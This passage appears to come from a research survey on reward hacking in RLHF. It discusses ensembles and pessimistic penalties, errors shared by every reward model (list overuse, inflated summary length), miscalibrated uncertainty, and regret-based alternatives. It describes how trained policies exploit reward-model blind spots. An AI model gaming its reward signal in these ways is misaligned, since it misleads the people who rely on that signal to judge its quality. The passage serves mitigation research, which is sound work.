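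In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, which ordinary answers rarely did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing answers in the expected format, which might help less in open-ended conversation.

### Errors that every model shares

If all ten models give a bad answer a score of 3, the mean, the minimum and the exact formula all give it 3. Eisenstein and colleagues found several real errors of this kind. After training for helpfulness, most of their models used lists in about half of their answers, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and made them copy more of the original text, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and made them leave out numbers. Both the individual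 reward models and the ensemble rewarded these changes.

Their explanation is that ensembles disagree most when familiar answers are close in quality, whereas far from the training data the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Wang and colleagues add that repeated training can make this worse, because the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other and often end up with the same blind spots.

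Eisenstein and colleagues suggest measuring how far an answer is from the training data, which is close to what Yu and colleagues do. This can flag an unfamiliar answer even if every reward model overrates it. It is less useful against lists, because 8% of ordinary answers already contained them, so no single list is unusual. Detecting the change requires comparing how often the old and new policies write lists.

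Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the raters themselves make the error. If they consistently prefer answers that merely sound right, more data shrinks the confidence set around a reward function that gives high scores for sounding right. Eventually all the reward functions in the set agree, and the pessimist has no uncertainty left to penalise.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

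These methods assume that the average error in the proxy is no larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states explicitly. Singha combines disagreement among several value estimates with disagreement among annotators, and discounts rewards more where either is high. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds, but the annotators were simulated. Real errors may not be largest where models or people disagree.

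If reward estimates are normally distributed and the models' spread is half what it should be, the variance penalty is only a quarter of the correct size. Hahami and colleagues note that standard training encourages this kind of problem because it records a preference shared by 51% of people the same way as one shared by 99%. They recommend keeping the degree of agreement in the labels and training with a measure that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the Brier score.

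A system that maximises a reward model's score minus an uncertainty penalty favours answers that the model overrates and whose uncertainty the penalty understates. A penalty that is accurate on typical answers can therefore be too small for the selected one, for the same reason that the original score was too high.

### Good answers that look unfamiliar

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the basic trade-off as fewer overestimates in exchange for more underestimates. It also shows that staying close to the policy that generated the data is a crude special case of penalising uncertainty, because it treats all departures from that policy alike.

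Suppose the planner can choose either the answer with eight scores of 3 and two of −1, or a familiar answer that every model scores 1. At $\tau=1$, the pessimistic formula gives the first answer 0.54, so the planner chooses the familiar one. It gains 2 points by doing so if the two low scores are correct, and loses 2 if the other eight are. A planner that weighted all ten models equally would choose the first answer, because its average score is 1.2 higher.

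One reply is to direct the pessimism at answers the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu and colleagues argue that keeping the whole distribution of answers close to the reference policy is too conservative, because it penalises unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes a similar argument about training. Its method fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, then optimises the policy without a KL penalty. The resulting policies were good but far from the reference policy, so a strong KL penalty would have excluded them.

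Other papers change the adversary's objective. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization For Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* proposes replacing maximin with minimax regret. In the example above, each answer has a maximum regret of 2, so this rule no longer favours the familiar one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) models preferences as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer people prefer. It replaces the expected result with a convex risk measure (Hahami and colleagues' formula is one), so that the outcome reflects the spread of preferences as well as their average.

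The most direct remedy for missing evidence is to collect it. Huang and colleagues note that methods which gather new feedback during training reduce overoptimisation, but are expensive. Hahami and colleagues cite a cheaper approach that sends an answer to a stronger AI judge only when the reward model is uncertain. In the three-action example, C's worst-case advantage over A was −0.54 after two comparisons. If C won ten more comparisons, it would rise to 1.71, above the best estimate for B. A pessimist would then have good reason to choose C.
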